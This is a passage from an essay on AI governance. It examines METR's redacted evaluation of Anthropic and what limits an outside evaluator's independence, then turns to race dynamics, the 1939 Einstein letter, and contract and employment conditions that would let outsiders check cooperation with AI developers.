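Access did produce public knowledge, as predicted, but the company also controlled what the public learned, as predicted. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details of what might slow progress down. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so the decision doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding something embarrassing. But knowing the split would have helped people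 judge whether Anthropic's safety staff have much influence.

Some critics think the arrangement does harm by looking like oversight. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too many friends at the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. One member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

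METR's report is evidence against part of the charge Gyges made in September, since an evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have drawn attention to the redactions. But a finding that Anthropic denied would be a better test of METR's independence. The report's main finding supported what Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already warned publicly, that AI was increasingly building its own successors.

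METR also notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Suppose an evaluator thinks publishing a harsh criticism is worth 2 units and another year of access is worth 10. If publishing carries a 30 percent chance that the company ends access, the expected loss is 3 units, which exceeds the 2 gained, so the evaluator will keep quiet even if the company never makes a threat. If the company had guaranteed access for the year, the evaluator would publish.

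The report could backfire if rivals who read that Anthropic has doubled its pace speed up too. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams that know more about one another's progress can take more risks. However, legislators who read the report may decide to slow everyone down. The timing suggests that the report may also have influenced Anthropic's announcement, five days later, that it had met its own threshold for accelerated research.

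### When opposing developers feeds the race

People who work with AI companies sometimes argue that the alternatives are more dangerous. For example, a campaigner who tells a government that AI will confer enormous power may persuade it to build AI faster. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with Leo Szilárd, that warned President Roosevelt about a possible German atomic bomb. The letter led to the first American government committee on uranium. The United States went on to build and use atomic bombs, though Germany never came close to having one. The letter's influence is uncertain, because the committee moved slowly and a British report in 1941 probably did more to persuade the Americans to build the bomb.

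Something similar may be happening with AI. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AI at least as capable as people. Its members were worried about China and might have recommended this even if no safety advocate had ever spoken to an official. But warnings about superintelligence do make it sound more worth having. Advocates can reduce this risk by explaining that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, since a weapon is much less attractive if nobody can control it.

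Bengio rejects the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, because neither country is prepared to build it safely. His reasoning is more convincing to people who mainly fear losing control of AI than to those who mainly fear what the Chinese government would do with it. Bengio also recalls that the United States offered in 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control, and that the offer failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Seeking restraint through governments can therefore also fail, even when one of them proposes it.

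Cooperation between companies cannot replace government action. Benton points out that developers who agreed with each other to slow down could face legal action under competition law, so they need governments to permit such an agreement. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full version of METR's report. That would remove Anthropic's control over who sees the evidence, but it would also show officials how fast AI is advancing, and some of them might want to go faster.

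### Conditions for checking cooperation

Someone who works with a developer can make it easier for others to judge whether the arrangement has gone wrong, most importantly by making freedom to publish a condition of the work. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, but readers still had to trust METR's judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that people can't develop safety standards this way, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI and outsiders need the evidence to develop them. A contract could let an independent referee decide on disputed redactions, or require the company to release the evidence after a year, when it would help competitors less.

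The same applies to employees. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls that his research team at Open Philanthropy wanted to explain its reasoning about AI so that even readers who didn't trust its staff could follow it. He then joined Anthropic to help design the character of its models. The job gave him influence that few outsiders have, but sceptical readers can check his work there only if Anthropic lets him explain it.

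People also need to be free to leave. OpenAI's old exit agreements, which barred criticism, obviously restricted that freedom, but ordinary pay can have a similar effect. An employee whose savings are mostly in company shares loses money by damaging the company, and one who has to give up shares on leaving, as Coxon did, loses money by leaving. An evaluator with no shares can still find it hard to leave if all its important work depends on one developer. METR could more easily stop working with Anthropic if several other companies gave it equally good access.

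Finally, people should decide in advance what would make them leave, and tell somebody who will hold them to it. Open Philanthropy could have announced in 2017 that Karnofsky would resign from OpenAI's board if it started a for-profit company without certain safeguards. A researcher who joined Anthropic because of its 2023 promise to hold back could have written to a friend that they would leave if the company dropped it. When Anthropic did so in February 2026, the researcher would have had to resign or explain to the friend why the promise no longer mattered. Some researchers would have had good reasons to stay, but others might have realized that they didn't.
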